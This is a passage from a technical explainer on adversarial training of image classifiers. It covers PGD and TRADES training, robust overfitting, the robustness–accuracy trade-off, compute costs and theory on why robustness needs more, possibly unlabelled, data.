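| Standard, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

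Under PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of accuracy under attack. In this comparison, the added capacity mainly reduced the accuracy lost on unaltered images when training for robustness.

An attacker without access to the network did less damage. When Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD examples on a separately trained copy, the wide network classified 64.2% of them correctly, compared with 50.0% when the same attack used the network's own gradients.

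The MNIST results were much better. At ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a PGD-trained network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 93.2% of digits altered by 40 steps of PGD. The strongest attack tested, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%. An ordinary network of the same design scored 6.4% under a single FGSM step.

Part of the reason is that MNIST is unusually easy to defend. The trained network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter and the ReLU after it set every pixel below some threshold to zero. Most of MNIST's black pixels stay below the threshold after a change of 0.3, so changes to them never reach the later layers. No such shortcut exists for CIFAR-10 photographs. Thresholding was only part of the defence even on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues built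 these features into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' objective trains only on attacked images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) derived a loss called TRADES that has such a setting.

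The derivation starts with two classes, labelled y = ±1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. An attacker can succeed on an image in two ways. Either the classifier is already wrong, or it is right but some allowed change x′ carries the image across the decision boundary. No image falls into both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

An image counts towards the natural error when f(x)y ≤ 0. If it counts towards the boundary error, then some x′ within the budget has f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, because the two scores have opposite signs. Training by gradient needs smooth quantities instead of counts, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each count with a loss φ that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or below. This gives an upper bound:

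robust error ≤ average of [ φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

where λ is any positive number. Zhang and colleagues proved a sharper version, and showed that no bound of that form can be tighter for every possible set of data.

For more than two classes, they replaced φ with the usual loss and moved λ outside the maximum, writing β for 1/λ. The version in common use is

L(f(x), y) + β max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

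where f(x) is now the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. These last changes are practical choices that the theorem does not cover, so the proof motivates the final loss without guaranteeing anything about a network trained with it.

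The ordinary loss trains the network to classify unaltered images correctly. The penalty trains it to give the same answers under attack, whether or not they are right. Because the penalty needs no labels, it was later convenient for training on unlabelled images. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large β pushes the network towards giving identical probabilities for every image, a useless solution that makes the penalty zero.

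In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 added another six percentage points under PGD and lowered clean accuracy by another five. The usual setting is β = 6, which *SORA* still used in 2026 for its comparison with TRADES.

Papers differ in the order of the two distributions. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the attacked prediction as the label, which gives KL(f(x′) ‖ f(x)) plus a term for the uncertainty of f(x′). Their released code uses the clean prediction as the label instead, as in the formula above. *SORA* uses the same order as the code, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first. If an attack moves a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5,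 0.5), the penalty is 0.37 in the code's order and 0.51 in the other. Zhang and colleagues say that either order will do, but comparing values of β between papers requires knowing which order each uses.

The attack in TRADES training also differs slightly from ordinary PGD. It takes gradient steps to increase the KL penalty, which is at its minimum when x′ = x. The gradient is zero there, so the attack starts from a tiny random displacement so that it can move.

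With β = 6 and a wide network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, where attackers needed changes 11.4% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

### How later attacks revised the scores

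Both groups published their networks and invited researchers to attack them. The table compares the networks' accuracy under PGD with the lowest accuracy later recorded in Mądry and colleagues' *mnist challenge* (2017), in Zhang and colleagues' list of attacks on TRADES, and on RobustBench. The AutoAttack figure for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 entry comes from RobustBench.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Lowest later accuracy |
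|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 88.00% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 95.60% | 92.46% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 52.92% |

The conjecture held up well for Mądry and colleagues' own networks: years of new attacks lowered their accuracy by less than two points. PGD was a less reliable test of TRADES, even with 1,000 steps. The gradient-free Square Attack cut the TRADES MNIST network's accuracy to 92.58%, three points lower than 1,000-step PGD did.

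Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the loss it maximises. On both groups' networks, PGD levelled off below the highest loss found by their adaptive version, at every fixed step size they tried. Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Across 43 models, average accuracy under the strongest standard version of PGD was 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with their loss based on ratios of logits. Adapting the step size as well lowered the average to 48.53%.

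The usual loss gives the attack almost no gradient to follow when the network is very confident. A higher loss also does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose one allowed change gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the answer is still right. Another allowed change gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss perfectly would pick the first change and miss the adversarial example.

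*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this a general objection to the method. Minimising a smooth upper bound on the error is sound for training, but an attack that maximises such a bound is not guaranteed to find an error. The paper's alternative, BETA, searches for misclassifications more directly. Its estimates of robustness almost match AutoAttack's, and training with it eliminates robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. The final models are about as robust as those from ordinary PGD training stopped at the best moment, so PGD's weakness as an attack seems to do less harm in training than in testing.

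A low training loss under PGD does not prove robustness. The guarantee in the min-max objective requires an upper bound on the true maximum loss, which PGD cannot provide with any number of steps or restarts. Training loss is also measured only on the training images.

### Changes that lasted

Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on training images than on test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs withstood attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. Two lasting additions to the method address this gap through the network's weights.

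Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which takes no part in training. After each update, the copy moves slightly towards the current weights:

average ← τ × average + (1 − τ) × current weights

With τ = 0.999, for example, the averaged copy reflects roughly the last thousand updates, and this copy is the one used after training. Averaging smooths out the jumps between updates and adds almost no computation. RobustBench lists one wide network trained on additional images both with and without averaging. The averaged version scores 62.54% under AutoAttack and the other 61.56%, and the averaged version also has higher clean accuracy. One pair is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but averaging is now routine in multi-step training, and the baseline in Pan and Yao's comparison uses it.

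Adversarial weight perturbation applies the min-max idea to the weights as well as the images. Its objective is

minimise over w: max ρ(w + v), with ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ in each layer

where w is the weights, v is a change to them and ρ is the robust loss. For each batch, the method attacks the images with PGD, then takes a gradient step on the weights that makes the loss on the whole batch worse. It computes the training gradient at these worsened weights, applies the update and removes v again. One step for v is enough in practice, so it adds little to the cost. The limit on v is relative to each layer's weights because weights differ widely in size between layers.

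A network that stays robust when its weights change slightly should also generalise better to new images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* tested this link by moving trained weights in random directions and measuring the robust loss, with new attacks generated at every point. The loss stayed flat around the weights until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then became steeper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. However, stopping training early gave the flattest loss of all the methods compared but not the best test robustness, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks on the training images.

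On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images scores 44.04% with Mądry and colleagues' method, 53.08% with TRADES and 56.17% with adversarial weight perturbation. The best entry for that architecture without extra images, from 2022, scores 58.04%. Improvements to the training procedure thus added about 12 points by 2020 and about two since. Weight perturbation also appears to help less when networks are trained with extra images, since on a slightly shallower network it reached 60.04%, compared with 59.53% for the original method of training on unlabelled images.

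The 2026 variants continue to adjust parts of this procedure but keep the min-max objective of 2017. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as random variables and derives a limit on robust error for new images that depends on how strongly the weights are correlated. It adds a penalty on that correlation, estimated from the outputs of each layer, and can be combined with TRADES or weight perturbation. *SORA* instead changes the attack, using second-order information (how the gradient changes) to strengthen fast training.

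## What does adversarial training cost?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images and takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. If it runs for too long, the model can also lose some of the robustness it gained. Researchers disagree most about whether better methods could recover the lost accuracy or whether robustness and accuracy inherently conflict.

### An example where the two must conflict

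Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p = 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

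Each of these weak features alone is almost useless, but their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the weak features. With 10,000 of them, η is 0.03. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly changes the first feature, which is always +1 or −1 beforehand.

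A classifier cannot escape by learning to recognise the attack. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the first feature is wrong and the weak features together point to the right label. In 95% of attacked inputs, the first feature is right and the weak features are misleading. Inputs from these two groups look exactly alike, so the classifier has to treat them the same way. Every percentage point of clean accuracy that it gains by trusting the weak features therefore costs 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

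robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, and at 99% it can be at most 19%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even when the exact data distribution is known.

The attack in the example changes the evidence so much that the best guess about the label changes too, but a perturbation of 8/255 to a photograph leaves a cat looking like a cat, so people can classify such photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. A robust model has to give up those features and the accuracy they provide.

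### Too little data, or the wrong loss?

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy when data are scarce, even when no allowed change to an input alters its correct answer.

Their simplest case is a linear model with three parameters. One training example fixes the third parameter and gives no information about the first two, whose true values are 2 and 0. Training picks the smallest parameters that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Now add a correctly labelled example, standing in for an adversarial one, that fixes only their sum, at 2. The smallest parameters that fit are now 1 and 1, so the first is closer to its true value and the second is further away. If the inputs have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second, adding this correct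 example raises the expected squared error from 4 to 11. The harm disappears once there are enough examples to fix every parameter.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the training set was larger. The two results may be different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens and then closes as data accumulate. Expecting the gap to close completely on photographs is an extrapolation. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images closed more than half of the gap, raising a PGD-trained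 network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the training loss. Mądry and colleagues' objective pushes the network to give an altered image the same label probabilities as the original. Suppose a blurry picture has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and an allowed change lowers that to 70%. A network that gives 70% for the altered picture is right, but the loss penalises it for not giving 90%. Training therefore produces a model that is too smooth. Writing p for the true probabilities and q for the network's, the two objectives are:

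- Mądry and colleagues: minimise the average of max KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′))
- Pang and colleagues: minimise the average of max KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′))

The true probabilities always minimise the second objective but not, in general, the first. Nobody knows p(x′) for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues derived bounds that connect the two objectives. Based on these bounds, they replaced the KL divergence in existing methods with squared error.

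Using squared error in the TRADES loss raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.47% to 83.50%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed (49.14% to 49.44%). With a wide network and a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.61%, again with little change under attack. Most of this second gain came from lowering β, the weight on the TRADES penalty, from 6 to 3, since squared error with β = 6 reached only 86.64%.

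Pang and colleagues accept that some conflict between accuracy and robustness remains in practice when data are limited. Their change also does not alter the definition of robust accuracy, provided the correct label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. That condition fails in Tsipras and colleagues' example, so the proof and the two replies can all be correct. The condition is plausible for photographs at the usual budgets, so much of the accuracy lost there probably reflects limited data and imperfect methods.

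### How large is the gap?

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate a comparable ordinary model is. For *VanillaBench*, Niklas Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 models on RobustBench with published figures for ordinary models. The last column of the table covers only the 90 robust models that Bunzel matched to an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Task | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below the same architecture |
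|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since the best ordinary models often have more accurate designs. It may still understate the loss of accuracy, because Bunzel took the ImageNet figures from older training recipes although newer ones exist, and about a quarter of the robust models in the first row had extra training data.

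The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, about 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, less than 14 points below. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap on that task, at 4.27 points.

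### Robust overfitting

Longer training seldom harms an ordinary network's accuracy on new images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does harm an adversarially trained network's robustness. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, cutting the learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update) at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and distinguished it from the sudden collapse of one-step training.

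The same decline appeared on four datasets under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues continued training a published ImageNet network, and its accuracy varied widely over the last few epochs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell by only 2.7 points.

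The finding undercut several claimed improvements. TRADES had scored 56.6%, almost ten points more than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, but Zhang and colleagues took that score from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its score fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with a wide network under the same 20-step attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training. Under AutoAttack, TRADES keeps a small lead, scoring 49.14% against 48.39% for plain PGD training in Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests, which averaged the scores of the best saved networks from five runs.

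Choosing the stopping point by looking at test accuracy would bias the score. Rice and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the best epoch. Without early stopping, the common remedies for overfitting all did worse:

| Remedy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|
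| Penalty on squared weights | 44.8% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 47.0% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 51.2% |

Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Gentler learning-rate schedules lowered peak robustness and did not prevent the later decline. Unlabelled images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone, and the two together reached 59.8%.

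### Why robustness declines

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, traced robust overfitting to the learning-rate cut during training. It began whenever they cut the rate, did not occur without a cut, and was worse when the cut was larger.

Their explanation relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training photograph of a cat. At a high learning rate, the network cannot fit many such cases and keeps getting them wrong. At a lower rate, it can memorise that this pattern means "cat". The rule is false outside the training set, and an attacker can easily exploit it by adding the dog-like pattern to a test photograph of a dog, which makes the network label it "cat".

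Wang and colleagues tested both halves of this account. They collected attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of the network. Without a learning-rate cut, the later versions got fewer than 25% right, but after a cut they got most of them right. The account also predicts that if the network often misclassified cats as dogs in training before the cut, it should increasingly misclassify dogs as cats in testing after it. They found that this reversed pattern grew steadily after the cut and was almost absent without one.

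Other evidence is also consistent with memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that test images which lose their robustness late in training are still classified correctly without an attack, so the network has not lost its general ability to recognise the classes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, confirmed that the robust loss becomes steeper around the trained weights during overfitting. Memorisation could produce that steepness, but the correlation between steepness and overfitting does not show which causes the other.

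Rival explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that wrong or ambiguous labels cause the overfitting, but Wang and colleagues object that ordinary training uses the same labels and hardly overfits. Pang and colleagues suggest that continued training makes the model smoother than the true probabilities. But in their one-dimensional demonstration, which had plenty of data, Mądry and colleagues' loss kept falling, whereas in Rice and colleagues' experiments it rose on test images. Excess smoothness therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

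The learning-rate cut also produces the jump to peak robustness, so leaving it out is not a good remedy. Wang and colleagues combined a milder cut with other changes that limit memorisation or strengthen the attack, and saw little or no overfitting even after 500 epochs. Adversarial weight perturbation also improves on early stopping alone. It scores 56.17% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while Pang and colleagues list Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD training at 53.42%, even though the latter used a wider network.

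### When overfitting does no harm

A network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, worked out when this happens in a simplified vision transformer. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to weight each patch.

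In their model, one patch of each image carries a signal of length ‖μ‖ that depends on the class, and the other patches contain only random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the noise level and d is the number of values per patch. An attacker may change each patch by a Euclidean length of up to τ. What happens depends on how τ compares with the signal:

- For small τ, attention learns to favour the signal patch. Overfitting is benign if N × SNR² is above some constant, where N is the number of training images.
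- For larger τ that is still below ‖μ‖, attention stays almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can still be benign, but that takes a larger N × SNR² and longer training.
- Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, every possible classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases, the error on new attacked images satisfies

robust error ≤ exp(−C d SNR² (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

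for some constant C. With τ = 0 this is the limit on clean error. If that limit is 0.01%, an attack half as long as the signal raises it to 10%.

In experiments on artificial data with 2 to 22 training examples, a boundary of the predicted form separated high accuracy from low. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report consistent results on photographs with added noise. The theory does not contradict Rice and colleagues' findings, because it requires d to grow at least as fast as N², which is far from the conditions of ordinary image training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so N² is 2.5 billion, but even a whole image has only 3,072 values.

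### Computation

An ordinary training iteration takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD needs both passes for each attack step and again for the parameter update, for a total of 11 forward and 11 backward passes. TRADES needs at least 12 of each because it also trains on the unaltered images.

The arithmetic increases by somewhat less than a factor of 11. In each layer, a training backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's inputs and another for its parameters, and each takes about as much work as a forward pass. An ordinary iteration therefore costs about three units, where one unit is a forward pass. The attack needs no parameter gradients, so each of its steps costs about two units. For an attack with K steps, the cost relative to ordinary training is

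(2K + 3)/3

If the software skips the unneeded parameter gradients during the attack, adversarial training takes about 7.7 times as much compute as standard training with ten attack steps, 5.7 times with seven and 1.7 times with one. Computing those gradients raises the ten-step figure to 11.

With batches of 128 images, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 78,000 iterations. Ten-step training requires roughly 860,000 forward passes and as many backward passes over those iterations. Once trained, a robust network takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary network of the same design.

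Early stopping also reduces the computation needed. A run that peaks just after epoch 100 can skip nearly half of a 200-epoch schedule, and checking for the peak by attacking 1,000 held-out images after each epoch adds only about 2% to the computation. Using fewer attack steps saves more per iteration. The best one-step methods in Pan and Yao's comparison took about half as long as multi-step training. This is a smaller saving than the formula suggests, partly because the penalties that keep these methods stable also need computation. In *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe another way to make a single step more effective, by starting from the perturbation found for the same image in the previous epoch. The attack then builds up over many epochs, but this requires storing one perturbation for every training image.

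## Why should robustness need more data, and why might the data need no labels?

Adversarially trained networks are much less robust on new images than on their training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed a reason for this gap, that a dataset large enough to train an accurate classifier may be too small to train a robust one. When they trained networks on subsets of SVHN of different sizes, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This experiment cannot rule out that a better training method would need less data, so they also proved their claim for an artificial problem simple enough to analyse exactly.

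### The Gaussian model

Each input x is a list of d numbers with a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1:

x = yμ + noise

Here μ is a fixed list of d numbers, and the noise added to each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, and the learner has to estimate μ. Schmidt and colleagues gave μ a Euclidean length of √d, so a typical entry of μ has size about 1, and made σ proportional to d^(1/4). When d is large, a single entry of a data point carries little information about its class, but all the entries together identify the class almost perfectly.

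A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Since each yx is centred on μ, averaging them over n labelled examples gives a natural choice of weights:

θ = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n

Each weight equals the matching entry of μ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n.

The robust error of any linear classifier has an exact formula in this model. For an input with y = +1, the score θ·x is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖₂, where ‖θ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of θ. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, the worst ℓ∞ change lowers the score by ε‖θ‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. The attack succeeds if the score ends up below zero, and the other class is a mirror image, so

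robust error = Q((θ·μ − ε‖θ‖₁)/(σ‖θ‖₂))

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error.

Noise in the weights does more harm under attack. The errors in different weights have random signs and mostly cancel in θ·μ, but they add up in ‖θ‖₁ because it takes absolute values. Each noisy weight therefore lets the attacker shift the model's output further.

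### A worked example

When d = 10,000, σ = 10, ε = 0.3 and every entry of μ is 1, a classifier with θ = μ has a clean error of Q(10) and a robust error of Q(7). Both are effectively zero, so a robust classifier exists.

After one labelled example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 10. Typical values are θ·μ ≈ 10,000 and ‖θ‖₂ ≈ 1,005, while ‖θ‖₁ ≈ 80,200, about eight times its value for θ = μ. This gives

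clean error ≈ Q(10,000/10,050) ≈ Q(0.995) ≈ 16%

robust error ≈ Q((10,000 − 0.3 × 80,200)/10,050) ≈ Q(−1.40) ≈ 92%

More labelled examples reduce the noise:

| Labelled examples | ‖θ‖₁ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,200 | 16% | 92% |
| 10 | 26,500 | 0.13% | 27% |
| 25 | 17,900 | under 0.001% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 11,700 | under 0.001% | 0.0002% |

With ten examples, the classifier is almost perfect on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can still fool it on more than a quarter of them.

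Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1% if σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). Averaging needs at most a constant times ε²√d examples to achieve a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets up to ε = 1/4.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the gap

Another learning method might need fewer examples than averaging, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that the possible saving is small. If

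n ≤ c ε²√d / log d

for a certain constant c, then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, or almost 50%. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input does as well, since no attack can change its answer and it is right half the time. The result averages over problems in which the entries of μ are themselves random draws from a standard normal distribution. Without some such condition it would be false, because an algorithm built for one particular μ would need no data.

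The proof starts by estimating μ from the n examples. The best estimate, m, is their average, shrunk towards zero. Given only these examples, new inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions of the same shape, centred on m and −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both distributions are then centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

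The remaining step is to estimate the largest entry of m. A typical entry has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d entries is roughly √(2 log d) times as big. When σ² is close to √d and n is much smaller, the largest entry stays below ε until n reaches about ε²√d/(2 log d).

The attack depends on the training examples, not the classifier, so one change per class fools every model trained on the same data. The attack in Tsipras and colleagues' example defeats any classifier, however much data it was trained on, but here the two true clouds remain far apart after the attack, and a classifier could learn where they are from enough data.

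*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the limit with an explicit constant, which shows how large d has to be before the limit matters. For the values in the worked example, this version rules out robust learning only from 0.12 examples or fewer, which is no restriction. With ε = 0.3, it rules out learning from a single example only once d reaches about 1.6 million. The 92% robust error above therefore shows that averaging failed, and the theorem does not imply that every other method would fail there too.

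*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) finds a gap of the same order for in-context learning, where a transformer learns a new task from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The paper studies simplified transformers trained on many Gaussian problems, with attacks limited by Euclidean length. Clean prediction needs one example in the prompt to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d.

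The gap also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every entry is either +1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, while linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to become robust. This rounding resembles the thresholding that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network learned. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

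### Why the extra data can do without labels

In the Gaussian model, extra examples help by averaging out the noise in the weights. The labels have a smaller job, which is to flip the inputs from the negative class so that they all line up with μ. Carmon and colleagues showed that an imperfect classifier can do the flipping. Their procedure is a form of self-training:

1. Average n labelled examples to get a first classifier.
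2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to each of ñ unlabelled inputs.
3. Average the pseudo-labelled inputs to get the final classifier.

They set σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), which makes n₀ the number of labelled examples that averaging needs for a clean error of at most one third. In the worked example, n₀ is 1. Their Theorem 2 applies when ε²√(d/n₀) is above a fixed constant and there are at least n₀ labelled examples. The final classifier then has an expected robust error of at most 0.1% if

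ñ ≥ 288 ε² n₀ √(d/n₀)

When all the examples have labels, the same guarantee holds with 4 in place of 288. Using unlabelled examples therefore multiplies the number of inputs needed by a constant that does not depend on d, while the number of labels stays at n₀.

For the proof, write ỹᵢ for the pseudo-label of input i and yᵢ for its true label. The final weights are

θ = γμ + average of (ỹᵢ × noiseᵢ), where γ = average of ỹᵢyᵢ

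A correct pseudo-label contributes μ to the average and a wrong one contributes −μ, so γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If more than half are correct, γ is positive and the first term points in the same direction as μ. Its shorter length doesn't matter, because a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights. The noise shrinks as ñ grows, so the angle between θ and μ approaches zero.

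The errors in the pseudo-labels depend on the noise in the inputs, which complicates the argument. The first classifier tends to mislabel inputs whose noise points along its weights, so the noise in that direction does not average out. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-labels, and Carmon and colleagues showed that the effect of the noise along the weights is too small to matter when d/n₀ is large.

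In the worked example, the classifier trained on one example gets about 84% of the pseudo-labels right, so γ = 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. After averaging ñ pseudo-labelled inputs, each weight is about 0.68 plus noise with standard deviation 10/√ñ. With 100 labelled examples, each weight was 1 plus noise with standard deviation 1. The ratio of signal to noise is the same in both cases when

ñ = 100/0.68² ≈ 216

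One label and 216 unlabelled inputs thus achieve the same result as 100 labelled examples. The part of the noise that does not average out has a length of about 5, compared with 68 for γμ.

The theorem's formula gives 2,592 unlabelled inputs for these values, mainly because the proof allows for much worse pseudo-labels, with γ as low as 1/6. The constant of 288 is best read as an artefact of the proof rather than a measure of how much extra data is usually needed when labels are missing.

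Carmon and colleagues point out that standard statistical methods other than self-training would also work with the unlabelled inputs in this model. *Robust Alignment* (2026) applies the same theory to a different training method and again finds that a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to √d closes the gap.

### Unlabelled data of the wrong kind

Theorem 2 assumes that the unlabelled inputs come from the same two clouds as the labelled ones, but images collected from the web will include many that belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues modelled this by letting only a share α of the unlabelled inputs be relevant and making the rest pure noise, centred on zero. The final weights become

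θ = αγμ + average of (ỹᵢ × noiseᵢ)

The irrelevant inputs multiply the signal by α and leave the noise about as large as before. Restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/α² times as many inputs in total. Since only a share α of these are relevant, the number of relevant inputs grows by a factor of 1/α. If half the inputs in the worked example were irrelevant, it would need about 860 inputs instead of 216, and about 430 of them would be relevant. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training cannot in general avoid needing these extra inputs, at least for some choices of μ.

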